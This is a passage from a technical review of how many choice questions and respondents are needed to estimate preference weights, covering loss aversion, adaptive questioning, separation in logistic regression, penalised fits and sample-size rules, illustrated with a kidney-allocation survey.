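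The two methods that squeeze values into a fixed range also make the estimates depend on the largest and smallest values in the question set, so the researcher can't safely compare people who answered different sets or predict choices between new lotteries. A researcher who wants to interpret θ should rescale utility, but one who cares only about α and has informative questions can leave it as it is.

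#### New questions or repeats, and how many

A researcher with time for 60 questions could ask 60 different ones or ask 15 questions four times each. In the simulations, asking different questions was as good or better on every measure and in every question set. With the no-dominance questions, for example, repeats raised the average error in α from about 21 to 25 percent. Different questions even gave better estimates of θ, which describes how consistent someone's choices are. These results assume that the model is right. Repeats are still useful for measuring response consistency without assuming any utility function.

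Accurate estimates required many choices even with good questions. Getting the average error in α down to 5 percent took 180 choices from the switching set. At that point the error in θ was still about 40 percent, or 14 percent with rescaling. With rescaling, getting the error in θ down to 10 percent took 300 choices, and getting it down to 5 percent took about 900. With the other two question sets, no realistic number of choices brought the error in α down to 5 percent. Published studies have used between ten and almost 200 choices to estimate an individual's utility function.

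These figures are close to a best case because the simulated people followed exactly the model the researchers fitted. Olschewski and colleagues expect richer models, including cumulative prospect theory, to do worse. Cumulative prospect theory needs at least one more parameter to describe how people treat probabilities.

### Loss aversion or a reluctance to gamble

Psychologists often measure loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, by asking people to accept or reject coin tosses such as winning $20 on heads and losing $10 on tails. In the simplest model,

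log odds of accepting = bias + s × (gain − λ × loss)

Here λ is loss aversion, s is sensitivity to money, and the bias is a general tendency to accept gambles if positive or refuse them if negative. Someone who refuses the coin toss to win $20 or lose $10 might have a λ above 2, or might weigh gains and losses equally but have a negative bias because they dislike gambling.

With many different gambles, the two explanations can in principle be told apart. A loss-averse person might accept a gamble only if the gain is more than twice the loss. A reluctant gambler might weigh gains and losses equally but accept only if the gain exceeds the loss by more than $6. Suppose both see all 100 combinations of gains and losses from $2 to $20, in steps of $2. Without noise, the loss-averse person accepts 20 gambles, the reluctant gambler accepts 21, and they differ on only seven. A little noise in the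 answers to those seven is enough to make the two people hard to distinguish.

In *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, Walasek and Stewart simulated answers to these 100 gambles for thousands of combinations of the parameters. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate fell below 1.99 in 30 percent of cases and above 2.62 in another 30 percent. Estimates of λ and the bias were strongly correlated. The simulations almost perfectly recovered the share of gambles that a person accepts, but that share mixes loss aversion with reluctance and changes if the survey offers different amounts.

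Fixing the bias at zero makes the estimate of λ look more certain, but the assumption of no bias is wrong for many people. In data from real participants, the model without a bias fitted significantly worse for 15 to 48 percent of them, depending on the experiment.

Asking more questions improves the estimates slowly. For a simulated person with a λ of about 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 after 64 questions and 0.07 after 640. A spread of 0.07 would be good enough for many purposes, so the "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong for a mildly loss-averse person who answers 640 questions. It is a fair warning for most published studies, which ask between 64 and 256. The errors are especially harmful when researchers relate λ to another trait. Walasek and Stewart simulated studies of 15 to 35 people in which true loss aversion correlated at 0.65 with a measure of brain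 activity. The correlations a researcher would have found ranged from −0.73 to 0.77, with a median of 0.10.

A second problem appears when people answer different questions. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, randomly split the questions from a large set of real lottery choices into halves. They found that participants' ranking by λ in one half had no relation to their ranking in the other. Noise alone would have changed the ranking much less. They attribute most of the instability to people's departures from the model, which distort λ differently in each half.

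#### A wider range of questions

Better questions can separate some of these explanations. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, asked Americans to choose between lotteries and sure amounts. Some lotteries offered only gains, some only losses, and some both. Choices involving only gains or only losses reveal the curvature of utility, so the researchers could attribute whatever curvature did not explain in the mixed lotteries to loss aversion. They also framed each question as a choice between two options, which reduces the tendency to decline an offer by default.

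The survey by Chapman and colleagues included gambles that lose money on average. Without such gambles, a researcher cannot tell someone who weighs gains and losses equally from someone who gives gains more weight, because both accept every favourable gamble. An earlier survey that found strong loss aversion offered 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average. When Chapman and colleagues offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, 60 percent of a representative sample of 1,000 people took it, compared with 28 percent of students. In their three representative samples, about half of the people gave gains more weight than losses.

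The model still has no separate term for reluctance to gamble. If someone avoids gambles only when a loss is possible, for reasons unrelated to its size, the estimate of loss aversion will include that reluctance.

### Choosing each question from the earlier answers

Chapman and colleagues used a computer to pick each person's next question based on their earlier answers, a method known as adaptive questioning or active learning. This addresses the main weakness of a D-efficient design, because the guess about the weights improves as the survey goes on.

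The computer starts with a prior, which is a probability for every candidate set of weights. For each question it might ask, it calculates how much the probabilities would change after each answer and averages over the two answers. This average is the question's expected information gain. The computer asks the question with the highest expected gain, updates the probabilities based on the answer, and repeats the process.

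Suppose a respondent might value a dependent at 2, 4, 8 or 16 life years, with equal probability, and gives the answer that fits their rate 90 percent of the time. Asking whether an extra dependent outweighs a loss of one life year would be useless, because the expected answer is yes at all four rates. Asking about a loss of six life years separates 2 and 4 from 8 and 16. If the answer is yes, the combined probability of 8 and 16 rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the best next question is about a loss of 12, which separates 8 from 16. The most useful question is one for which the likely rates strongly predict different answers. If yes and no are equally probable at every rate, the answer is also unpredictable, but it reveals nothing about which rate is right.

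In *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) used 20 questions to estimate each person's loss aversion and risk aversion. Their prior treated all values of λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, from 0.1 to 4.5 as equally likely. Its average was 2.3, so it did not favour their finding that many people give gains more weight than losses. They report that in simulations the method was about twice as accurate as established ways of measuring these preferences. If that means half the error, a fixed survey would need roughly four times as many questions to match it. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, the estimates were also more stable over time and quicker to collect.

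#### When adaptive questions lose their advantage

These savings depend on the earlier answers being a good guide to the later ones. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested what happens when they are not. Their simulated people compared cases with 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. The researchers fitted a weighted sum and checked how many of 1,000 new choices it predicted correctly. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods, a Bayesian one that maximised the expected information gain and a simpler one that picked the pair whose answer was least certain under the current fit.

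Both adaptive methods beat random questions as long as preferences stayed the same. The researchers then changed the simulated people's weights partway through, for example so that they ignored all but one feature or had entirely new values. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method was usually ahead again within ten to 20 more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the survey. Their choice of questions still depended partly on answers that no longer reflected the person's preferences.

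The effect of noise depended on its source. When the simulated people had fixed weights but made errors in comparing the two utilities, the Bayesian method kept its advantage over random questions even at high levels of noise, while the simpler method lost its advantage as the noise grew. When the weights varied from one question to the next, both methods did no better than random questions at almost every level of noise. It is hard to tell from the kidney surveys which kind of noise real participants have, since either would make people change some of their answers.

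Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who did not use a weighted sum. Some followed a short series of if-then rules, such as favouring anyone over 50 regardless of exact age. For these people, adaptive questions were about as accurate as random ones or worse when there were few features. With many features, the Bayesian method was slightly more accurate than random questions after 30 questions. Adaptive methods had a clearer advantage when people departed only slightly from a weighted sum, for example when only a few pairs of features interacted. Leaving out features that the person cared about reduced both accuracy and the advantage of adaptive methods.

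If the model is wrong, adaptive questions can do harm even when their number is unlimited. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this by fitting a straight line to a curve. The line is a reasonable compromise if the data cover the whole curve evenly, but if they come from only one part, it fits well there and badly elsewhere. Adaptive methods concentrate on the questions that would be most informative if the model were right, so they may leave large parts of the range uncovered. In the paper's simulations, which included a preference-learning experiment, the resulting bias grew as the model became more wrong and shrank when the model assumed more noise.

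Adaptive surveys can also make people's estimates hard to compare, because each person answers different questions. If the model is wrong, differences in the questions can produce differences in the estimates. Walasek and Stewart therefore argue that researchers who want to relate λ to other traits should give everyone the same questions, which rules out adaptive questioning.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. If preferences are likely to settle during the survey, Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding the first few answers or giving recent answers more weight. They also suggest allowing for interactions in the model and using a fixed set of questions that proved informative with earlier respondents. A researcher who still prefers adaptive questions could reserve part of the survey for randomly chosen pairs that everyone answers, and use those answers to check the predictions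 of the model fitted to the adaptive questions.

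## Deciding how many choices to ask of one person

Good questions reduce the number of answers a study needs, and the Fisher information gives a first estimate of that number. The estimate is too low when there are few answers per weight, because the fitted weights then tend to be too large and are sometimes infinite.

### The standard error of one weight

Suppose the feature differences average zero over the questions and are uncorrelated with each other. Each weight then has its own approximate formula:

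standard error ≈ 1 / √(number of choices × average p(1 − p) × variance of the feature difference)

This example uses eight independent features, each rescaled so that the difference between the two patients has a variance of 1. If every true weight is 0.75, the average p(1 − p) is about 0.15, and the participant picks the patient with the higher utility nearly 80 percent of the time. With 60 choices, the standard error of each weight is 1/√(60 × 0.15), or 0.33, and a typical 95 percent interval runs from 0.10 to 1.40. The figures here and in the table below are rough calculations for illustration, not published results.

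| Choices | Standard error | Typical 95% interval for a weight of 0.75 | Typical 95% interval for the ratio of two such weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.10 to 1.40 | 0.12 to 8.2 |
| 120 | 0.24 | 0.29 to 1.21 | 0.35 to 2.9 |
| 240 | 0.17 | 0.42 to 1.08 | 0.51 to 2.0 |
| 960 | 0.08 | 0.59 to 0.91 | 0.73 to 1.4 |

Halving the error takes 240 choices, or four sessions of the kidney survey, assuming the weights stay the same between sessions. Even the sign of a weight can be uncertain after one session of 60 choices. If the true weight were 0.75, its estimate would differ significantly from zero about 61 percent of the time. If it were 0.30, that would happen only about 14 percent of the time.

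Studies often aim to estimate exchange rates between features, but these are ratios of weights, which are much harder to estimate precisely. In the example the true ratio is 1, but after 60 choices the data are compatible with anything from about an eighth to eight. The interval extends much further above 1 than below it because the weight in the denominator might be close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge result. With 40 choices, the interval for the denominator would include zero, so the interval for the ratio would have no upper limit. The ratio intervals in the table use Fieller's method, which keeps every ratio r for which the first weight minus r times the second is compatible with zero. The more common delta method, which adds and subtracts two standard errors, would give −0.2 to 2.2 for 60 choices and miss the larger ratios that are also compatible with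 the data.

Under the same formula, a researcher can also gain precision by changing which pairs the survey shows. Suppose half of all patients have a record of violent crime. If the survey pairs patients at random, the two differ on this feature only half the time, and the variance of the difference is 0.5. If the survey always pairs a patient who has a record with one who does not, the variance is 1, and about half as many choices give the same precision, as long as the answers don't become much more predictable. Correlation between features increases the number of choices needed. If the other features account for half the variation in one feature's differences, estimating its weight with the same precision takes twice as many choices.

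Even for independent features, the formula slightly underestimates the error because it ignores that large feature differences tend to make answers less uncertain. If the features are normally distributed, accounting for this raises the error in the example from 0.33 to about 0.37.

### When the weights fit every answer

With few answers, the fit may have no finite solution at all. Suppose a participant answers five questions about patients who differ in life years and dependents:

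| Pair | Life years, A minus B | Dependents, A minus B | Choice | Value of one dependent that fits the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −1 | A | Less than 10 life years |
| 2 | −8 | +1 | B | Less than 8 |
| 3 | −2 | +1 | A | More than 2 |
| 4 | +5 | −2 | B | More than 2.5 |
| 5 | −6 | +2 | A | More than 3 |

Any value between three and eight life years per dependent predicts all five choices. With weights of 0.1 per life year and 0.4 per dependent, the likelihood of the answers is 0.07. Multiplying both weights by ten raises it to 0.72, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to almost 1. Scaling up both weights always improves the fit, so the maximum-likelihood weights are infinite, a problem called separation.

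A perfectly consistent person's fitted weights should be infinite, because they are measured relative to the noise scale, which is zero here. More questions would narrow the range of three to eight, but the weights would stay infinite. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) describes the same trade-off for people who make a few mistakes. Stronger preferences make the direction of the weights, meaning their relative sizes, easier to estimate, but can make their overall size harder to estimate.

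Separation does not prove that a person is consistent, though. Thomas Cover's 1965 formula gives the chance that some set of weights fits random answers. Someone who tossed a coin for all five pairs in the table would produce separated answers 31 percent of the time. With eight weights, the chance is 50 percent after 16 coin tosses and still 5 percent after 24.

Often only one weight is infinite. Suppose a participant gives conflicting answers about life years and dependents but never favours a patient with a record of violent crime over one without. The weight on crime then grows without limit while the others settle at finite values. Statisticians call this quasi-complete separation, because the crime feature predicts every answer where the two patients differ on it but doesn't help predict the rest. Features with only two or three levels are especially prone to it.

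Separation is normal in short surveys. Kessels, Jones and Goos, in *Using Firth’s method for model estimation and market segmentation*, asked 448 people to choose between pay packages that combined a salary increase, a bonus, extra vacation and flexible hours. Each person answered 12 questions with three options, and the model had eight weights. When they fitted the model to each person's answers individually, the answers of 386 people (86 percent) were separated.

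The software may not report the problem. It tries larger and larger weights until the likelihood almost stops improving, then returns the last ones it tried. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, simulated thousands of small data sets with one feature, eight observations and a true weight of 1.39. They left out only the fits that the software flagged as unfinished. The average estimate was too high by 0.9 to 41, depending on the stopping rule.

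Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a sum under constraints, gives a reliable check for separation. It searches for weights between −1 and 1 that never give a rejected option higher utility than the chosen one, and among those it maximises the total utility gap in favour of the chosen options. If the maximum is above zero, the answers are separated. Researchers can run this check on every participant before fitting a model. They shouldn't simply drop those who fail, since they include the most consistent participants and those with the strongest preferences.

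### Penalties that keep the weights finite

Adding a penalty for large weights to the log-likelihood guarantees a finite fit. Ridge regression subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. This is equivalent to giving each weight a normal prior centred on zero. The statistician David Firth proposed a penalty that needs no such setting. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information:

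penalised log-likelihood = log-likelihood + ½ ln |Fisher information|

As the weights grow, the model's predictions become almost certain, the information falls towards zero and its logarithm falls without limit. That fall eventually outweighs any gain in fit. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, prove that the estimates are always finite and that the penalty pulls the predicted probabilities towards 50 percent.

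With a single weight, Firth's method amounts to adding half an answer to each side. In the earlier example, where the patient with an extra dependent was picked seven times out of ten, this lowers the weight from ln(7/3), or 0.85, to ln(7.5/3.5), or 0.76. If that patient were picked all ten times, maximum likelihood would give infinity, while Firth's method would give ln(10.5/0.5), or 3.0.

That 3.0 comes largely from the penalty. If the participant answered 60 such questions, again all the same way, the estimate would rise to 4.8. Under ridge regression, ten answers that all agreed would give a weight of 1.6, 3.3 or 5.2, depending on whether the prior had a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 10. The ten answers themselves set only a lower limit, because they would be implausible if the weight were below about 1.6 but are compatible with any larger weight. A study should therefore report such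 a weight as "at least 1.6" and shouldn't use the point estimate to say that one consistent person cares more about dependents than another does.

When the answers are not separated, the penalty has a smaller and mostly helpful effect. Rainey and McCaskey (2021) point out in *Estimating logit models with small samples* that maximum-likelihood weights from small samples are too far from zero on average. Firth devised his method to remove most of this bias, and finite estimates under separation were a by-product. In one group of simulations by van Smeden and colleagues, with six to ten observations of the rarer outcome per feature, maximum likelihood overestimated weights by 8 percent on average and 31 percent at worst. Firth's method was off by less than 1 percent on average and 3 percent at worst, and its typical error was also smaller.

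Ridge regression requires more decisions, because its results depend on the strength of the penalty and the units of the features. Measuring life years in months, for example, would change the fit. But ridge regression also lets the researcher add knowledge about plausible weights. *A simple method for estimating preference parameters for individuals* (Frischknecht, Eckert and colleagues, 2014) developed a penalised logit for individuals that relies on weaker prior assumptions than the usual method, which learns the prior from other participants.

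### How inflation grows with the number of weights

Both problems depend mainly on the number of weights per answer and on how strong the preferences are. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) proved that the chance of a finite fit drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 once the number of weights per answer rises above a threshold. They assumed that the numbers of weights and answers are both large and that the features follow a normal distribution.

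| Situation | Threshold (weights / answers) | Answers needed per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are coin tosses | 0.50 | 2 |
| Eight weights of 0.75, as in the example | about 0.33 | about 3 |
| Features have no effect, but 90% of answers are the same | 0.255 | about 4 |
| Perfectly consistent choices | 0 | No number is enough |

The second row comes from evaluating their formula for the example, and the others are their own results. The third row is relevant to surveys that ask people to accept or reject gambles, where someone who accepts nine out of ten provides few refusals to learn from. In simulations of this case with 4,000 answers, the fit was always finite when the ratio was below 0.24 and never finite when it was above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves that similar thresholds exist for many other two-option choice models and feature distributions.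 With only 60 answers, the change around the threshold is more gradual, so a researcher should keep the ratio well below it.

Fitted weights can be finite and still be badly wrong. In a companion paper, *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 answers from models with strong preferences, about as strong as those in the eight-weight example.

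| | 5 answers per weight | 10 answers per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation of the weights | 1.50 times | 1.17 times |
| Actual spread of the estimates, relative to the classical formula | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

The weights are too large because the model partly fits the noise. Each extra weight lets it match a few more accidental answers, which makes the person look more predictable than they are. In a logit model, more predictable choices produce larger weights. For example, an option that the person would really pick 88 percent of the time has a utility gap of 2. With five answers per weight, the model would estimate that gap as 3 on average, which corresponds to picking the option 95 percent of the time.

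The ordinary confidence intervals are also too narrow, because the software calculates them from the classical formula. With five answers per weight, an irrelevant feature tested as significant 10.8 percent of the time at the 5 percent level and 3.3 percent of the time at the 1 percent level.

A kidney survey with 60 answers and eight weights has 7.5 answers per weight, which falls between the two columns. The theory assumes many weights, so it is only a rough guide here, but it suggests that the estimated weights would be about 20 to 40 percent too large and the true standard error noticeably above 0.33. Exchange rates are less affected because the inflation multiplies all the weights by the same factor on average and so cancels in their ratio, although the extra spread remains.

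Sur and Candès also propose a correction. The researcher fits the model to smaller and smaller random subsets of the answers until they become separated, infers preference strength from the subset size at which this happens, and calculates the inflation factor from that strength. In their example, the method estimated a factor of 1.51, and the true value was 1.50. The estimate would be much less precise with a single person's 60 answers. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that the correction is unavailable when no finite fit exists, which is when short surveys most need it.

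### The rule of ten events per variable

Medical researchers usually choose the sample size for this kind of model by requiring ten "events", meaning observations of the rarer outcome, per variable. In a survey of patient pairs, A and B are each chosen about half the time, so the rule requires 20 choices per weight. A model with eight weights would need 160 choices, and a 60-question survey would provide fewer than four events for each weight.

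The evidence for requiring ten events per variable is thin. Van Smeden and colleagues compared three well-known simulation studies of the rule. Peter Peduzzi's team found no major problem above ten events per variable in the 1996 study to which the rule is usually traced. Eric Vittinghoff and Charles McCulloch later found severe problems mainly between two and four events per variable, while Delphine Courvoisier's team found substantial problems even above ten.

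According to van Smeden and colleagues, the studies disagree partly because they simulated different effect sizes and numbers of variables, and partly because none dealt adequately with separated data sets. Discarding these data sets removes the ones with the strongest apparent effects, which makes maximum likelihood look better than it is. In their own simulations, discarding them could even make an overestimate look like an underestimate. They also found that, at a given number of events per variable, bias was smaller in models with more variables because the total sample was larger. Therefore, no single number of events per variable can guarantee a given accuracy.

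Sur and Candès go further and reject such rules altogether for models with many features. However, their simulations used five and ten answers per weight, which is 2.5 and five events per variable when the answers split evenly. The simulations show that the popular advice to collect five or ten answers per weight is unsafe, but they don't test ten events per variable.

For a study of one person, the rule's greater weakness is that it ignores precision. With the 160 choices it requires, the standard error in the eight-weight example would still be 0.20, and the interval for a weight of 0.75 would run from 0.35 to 1.15. Following the rule makes the fit unlikely to break down, but a researcher who needs to know a weight to within 0.25 would need about 410 choices.

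Researchers also sometimes count participants when they should count events. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* reports a sample size planned around ten patients per variable instead of ten events. Only 18 of the 115 patients had the outcome of interest, so the six-variable model had three events per variable. The equivalent mistake in a choice survey would be to count 100 questions about gambles as 100 useful answers when the person refused only ten of the gambles.

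### Sample size for a fixed set of questions

The theory of Candès and Sur treats the features as random draws, but a survey designer chooses them. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, analyse the logit model for a fixed list of pairs, which the researcher may repeat any number of times. Their first theorem gives a number of answers that is enough for a finite fit with high probability. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

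B³ × μ × d^1.5

Here d is the number of weights, and B is the most lopsided odds any question produces. The coherence μ measures how unevenly the questions cover the weights, and it is 1 when the coverage is perfectly even. For example, suppose there are two weights and each depends on a different question. If the researcher asks each question 50 times, μ is 1. If the researcher asks one question 99 times and the other once, μ is 50, because almost all the information about one weight comes from a single answer.

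Under the theorem, doubling the number of weights multiplies the sufficient number of answers by about 2.8 if everything else stays the same. The theorem can't be used to look up a sample size because it leaves a constant unspecified. Also, odds of 20 to 1 would make B³ equal to 8,000.

The formula at the start of this section approximates the classical standard error, which is also the smallest error that any unbiased method can achieve. Li and Xu show that maximum likelihood needs more answers to come close to this limit than to produce a finite fit. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Its bias shrinks faster, in proportion to the number itself, but can be larger when there are few answers. The number of answers sufficient to bring the overall error close to the limit grows with d^1.5 if all combinations of weights are about equally hard to estimate,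 and with d² if one combination is much harder than the rest. In the second case, doubling the number of weights would take four times as many answers.

Li and Xu tested the theory on simulated choices, with 3,000 repetitions for each sample size. One experiment used 50 weights and artificial features. The other started from a survey in which 367 university employees compared flights by price, emissions, departure airport and number of stops. Its model had 24 weights because it let the effect of each flight feature depend on the respondent's age, flying habits and other characteristics. They estimated these weights from the real answers, rescaled them, and simulated new answers to questions chosen by a D-optimal design.

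| | 24 weights (flights) | 50 weights (artificial) |
|---|---|---|
| Finite fits are rare or in the minority | 24 to 48 answers | up to 150 answers |
| Almost every fit is finite | about 192 | before 354 |
| Maximum likelihood is close to the smallest possible error | well above 192 | about 1,650 |

In the flight experiment, almost every fit was finite at 192 answers, or eight per weight, but the error was still substantially above the limit. The 60-question kidney survey had slightly fewer answers per weight. The 50-weight model needed 33 answers per weight before maximum likelihood performed as well as the classical formula implies. Both experiments used efficient questions and choices that followed the fitted model exactly, so real surveys are likely to need more.

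Firth's method was steadier in both experiments. With the flight data, its error fell smoothly from 128 answers onward and almost reached the limit at 576, or 24 answers per weight. Li and Xu recommend it as the default for small samples, although nobody has yet proved comparable guarantees for it.

### Interactions and curves multiply the weights

All these requirements depend on the number of weights, which can be far larger than the number of features. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* makes the same point about the ten-events rule, which should be applied to every estimated parameter instead of every named variable.

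Eight weights are enough for eight features only if each feature has a straight-line effect that does not depend on the others. If the tenth extra life year counts for less than the first, the model needs a curve, the simplest being a squared term for each feature. If dependents matter more for patients who stand to gain many life years, the model needs an interaction, which is an extra weight on the product of two features. Eight features form 28 pairs, so there are 28 possible interactions of this kind. The table assumes that every feature takes at least four values, since a yes-or-no feature cannot have a curve.

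| Model for eight features | Weights | Answers per weight with 60 choices | Choices for ten events per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 8 | 7.5 | 160 |
| Straight lines and squares | 16 | 3.8 | 320 |
| A separate weight for each of four levels | 24 | 2.5 | 480 |
| Straight lines and all pairwise interactions | 36 | 1.7 | 720 |
| Straight lines, squares and interactions | 44 | 1.4 | 880 |
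| Separate levels and all their interactions | 276 | 0.2 | 5,520 |

At the preference strength in the example, finite estimates need about three answers per weight. With 60 choices, the model with squares barely meets that requirement. The models with 24 or more weights don't, and would usually give infinite estimates. The last three have fewer than two answers per weight, so they could fit coin tosses perfectly more than half the time. A penalty would give finite estimates for all of them, but those estimates would mostly reflect the penalty.

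A researcher with one person and one session can therefore add only a few extra terms and should choose them before looking at the answers. Interviews can suggest which terms to add and whether to replace the count of dependents with a yes-or-no feature for having any, which adds no extra weight. Trying all 28 interactions one at a time and keeping the best does not avoid this limit, because at the 5 percent level one or two would look significant by chance even if the person's true model had none.

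## Deciding how many people to ask when a group is the target

A hospital that wants its allocation software to follow patients' values may only need the average weights across all patients. The researcher can then combine answers from many people, so nobody has to answer the hundreds of questions needed for a precise individual estimate. The error now has two parts, which Orme (2010), in *Sample Size Issues for Conjoint Analysis*, calls measurement error and sampling error. (Conjoint analysis is the marketing name for surveys of this kind.) Asking each person more questions reduces measurement error, which comes from noise in their answers. Sampling error comes from chance differences in who takes part, so only asking more people reduces it. Neither remedy corrects the error that arises if the people who refuse to take part have different values from those who agree.

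### The Johnson–Orme rule

The best-known rule for the number of people comes from Richard Johnson and Bryan Orme of Sawtooth Software, a company that sells survey software:

N ≥ 500c / (ta)

- N is the number of people.
- t is the number of questions each person answers.
- a is the number of options in each question, not counting "none of these".
- c is the number of levels, or distinct values, of the feature that has the most.

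If the feature with the most levels has three, and each person answers eight questions with two options each, N is 500 × 3 / (8 × 2) = 93.75, so the survey needs 94 people. *Developing a patient-centered community-based model for management of multi-drug resistant tuberculosis*, a study in Uganda, used these inputs and added 10 percent for non-response, for a total of 104.

The aim is for respondents to see each level about 500 times in total. Here 94 people see 1,504 options, or about 500 for each of the three levels. If all the answers were independent, 500 views would be enough to estimate how often people choose options with a given level to within about four percentage points. For a model with interactions, c becomes the largest product of the numbers of levels of any two features. With two three-level features, c is 9 and the survey needs 282 people.

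Orme describes 500 as a minimum for researchers who cannot afford more and recommends 1,000 where possible. He worries that people use the rule to justify samples that are too small. According to Sawtooth Software's *Sample Size Rule of Thumb for Choice-Based Conjoint (CBC)*, the rule dates from a time when researchers could estimate weights only for a whole group.

The formula has no term for the size of the weight the researcher hopes to detect, how well the questions separate the features, or how much people differ from each other. It also gives 94 people whether the survey has two features or ten. Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek (2023) tested how much these omissions matter in *Sample size selection for discrete choice experiments using design features*. They generated 5,916 efficient designs with known weights, calculated how many people each design needed to detect the weight that was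 hardest to detect, and kept the 5,199 designs that needed at least ten. They compared these numbers with the Johnson–Orme rule and several alternatives. Depending on the method, 20 to 40 percent of the designs had less than an 80 percent chance of detecting that weight. The shortfall was severe when the weight was below 0.2 and rare when it was above 0.3. Their own simple rule, 150 choices for every weight in the model, did somewhat better than Johnson and Orme's.

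Health researchers still rely on the Johnson–Orme rule. *Preoperative information needs and preferences of refractive surgery patients*, based on a survey from 2025, calls it "one of the most widely cited and accepted standards". Bertoni, Chattopadhyay and Gu (2026), in *Medical Brain Drain*, used the rule as a benchmark for a survey of Italian medical students. By that rule, they needed 63 or 94 respondents, depending on whether turning down both jobs counts as an option. They did no formal power calculation and warn that the benchmark cannot replace one.

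The rule can give very low numbers, and researchers do not always apply it correctly. *Information Needs for HPV Vaccination Among Different Female Population Groups in China* reports a minimum of 18 people. *Preferences for community-based asynchronous-review eye clinics in the UK* reports 78, although its stated inputs give 63, and *Preferences of healthcare providers regarding future follow-up care* reports 84, although its inputs give 42. The harm is smaller than these figures suggest, because many researchers recruit far more people than the rule requires. Bertoni and colleagues had 527 respondents, and *Quantifying patient preferences for inpatient pharmacist consultation* reports a minimum of 84 but a target of 300.

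### Calculating the number from the planned questions

*Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2015) sets out a method for choosing sample size that accounts for the questions asked and the size of the weight being estimated. Suppose a kidney survey describes patients by two features with three levels each, life years gained (10, 15 or 20) and number of dependents (zero, one or two). Each person answers eight questions, so the Johnson–Orme rule gives a sample of 94 people. The researcher wants to know whether people give any weight to dependents.

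1. **Significance level.** The researcher accepts a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that does not exist. If dependents can only count in a patient's favour, the corresponding value of the normal distribution is 1.645.
2. **Power.** The researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The corresponding value is 0.842.
3. **Model.** The researcher will fit a logit model with one weight per feature.
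4. **Guessed weights.** A pilot suggests 0.10 per life year and 0.20 per dependent.
5. **Design.** The researcher lists the planned questions and uses the guessed weights to calculate the chance of each answer:

| Question | Life years, A minus B | Dependents, A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +2 | 35% |
| 2 | −5 | +2 | 48% |
| 3 | −10 | +1 | 31% |
| 4 | −5 | +1 | 43% |
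| 5 | 0 | +2 | 60% |
| 6 | 0 | +1 | 55% |
| 7 | −10 | 0 | 27% |
| 8 | −5 | 0 | 38% |

6. **Variance matrix.** The researcher adds up the Fisher information of the eight questions. The total is 82.2 for life years, 3.58 for dependents and −10.4 for the two together. Inverting this two-by-two table gives a variance of 0.443 for the weight on dependents if one person answers, so the standard error is 0.666.
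7. **Number of people.** The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, which gives

n > [(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.666 / 0.20]² = 68.6

The survey needs 69 people. Estimating the weight on life years would take only 12, but the researcher has to plan for the weight that requires more people. ERIM, a research institute in Rotterdam, hosts R code for the last two steps.

The answer depends heavily on the guess in step 4:

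| True weight per dependent | People needed | Johnson–Orme rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 19 | 94 |
| 0.20 | 69 | 94 |
| 0.10 | 273 | 94 |

If the true weight were 0.10, a survey of 94 people would have only a 43 percent chance of detecting it. The researcher can also base the calculation on the smallest weight that would matter for the decision instead of the weight they expect.

If dependents might count for or against a patient, 1.96 replaces 1.645 and the number of people needed rises from 69 to 88. Some formulas, including the one in *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024), leave out power. Such a formula would give 30 people in the example, but a survey of that size would miss the effect half the time. According to the same paper, a design that halves the variance of a weight also halves the number of people needed.

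Real studies show similar gaps between the two approaches. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues calculated the sample size for a survey about drugs that prevent hip fractures, with 16 questions per person. Their method required 190 people to detect a weight of 0.21, while the Johnson–Orme rule would have given 63. For a survey about contact tracing in Singapore, *The value of social interactions and incentives* used their method with pilot data and calculated a sample size of 1,481 people.

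Some researchers decide the calculation isn't worth doing. *What influences emergency general surgeons' treatment preferences for patients requiring nutritional support?* lists the inputs but reports no calculation, on the grounds that the target population was small and that slightly more than 100 people are usually enough. Britain's National Health Service had 4,889 general surgeons at the time. A small population reduces the sampling error, but only by about 1 percent for a sample of 100 out of 4,889. Orme's example of a population small enough to matter is a parents' association with 100 members.

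### More people or more answers from each

The calculation above treats 552 answers from 69 people as if they came from 552 different people. This is too optimistic if people have different weights, because someone who cares unusually strongly about dependents affects eight answers at once. A rough formula separates the two kinds of error:

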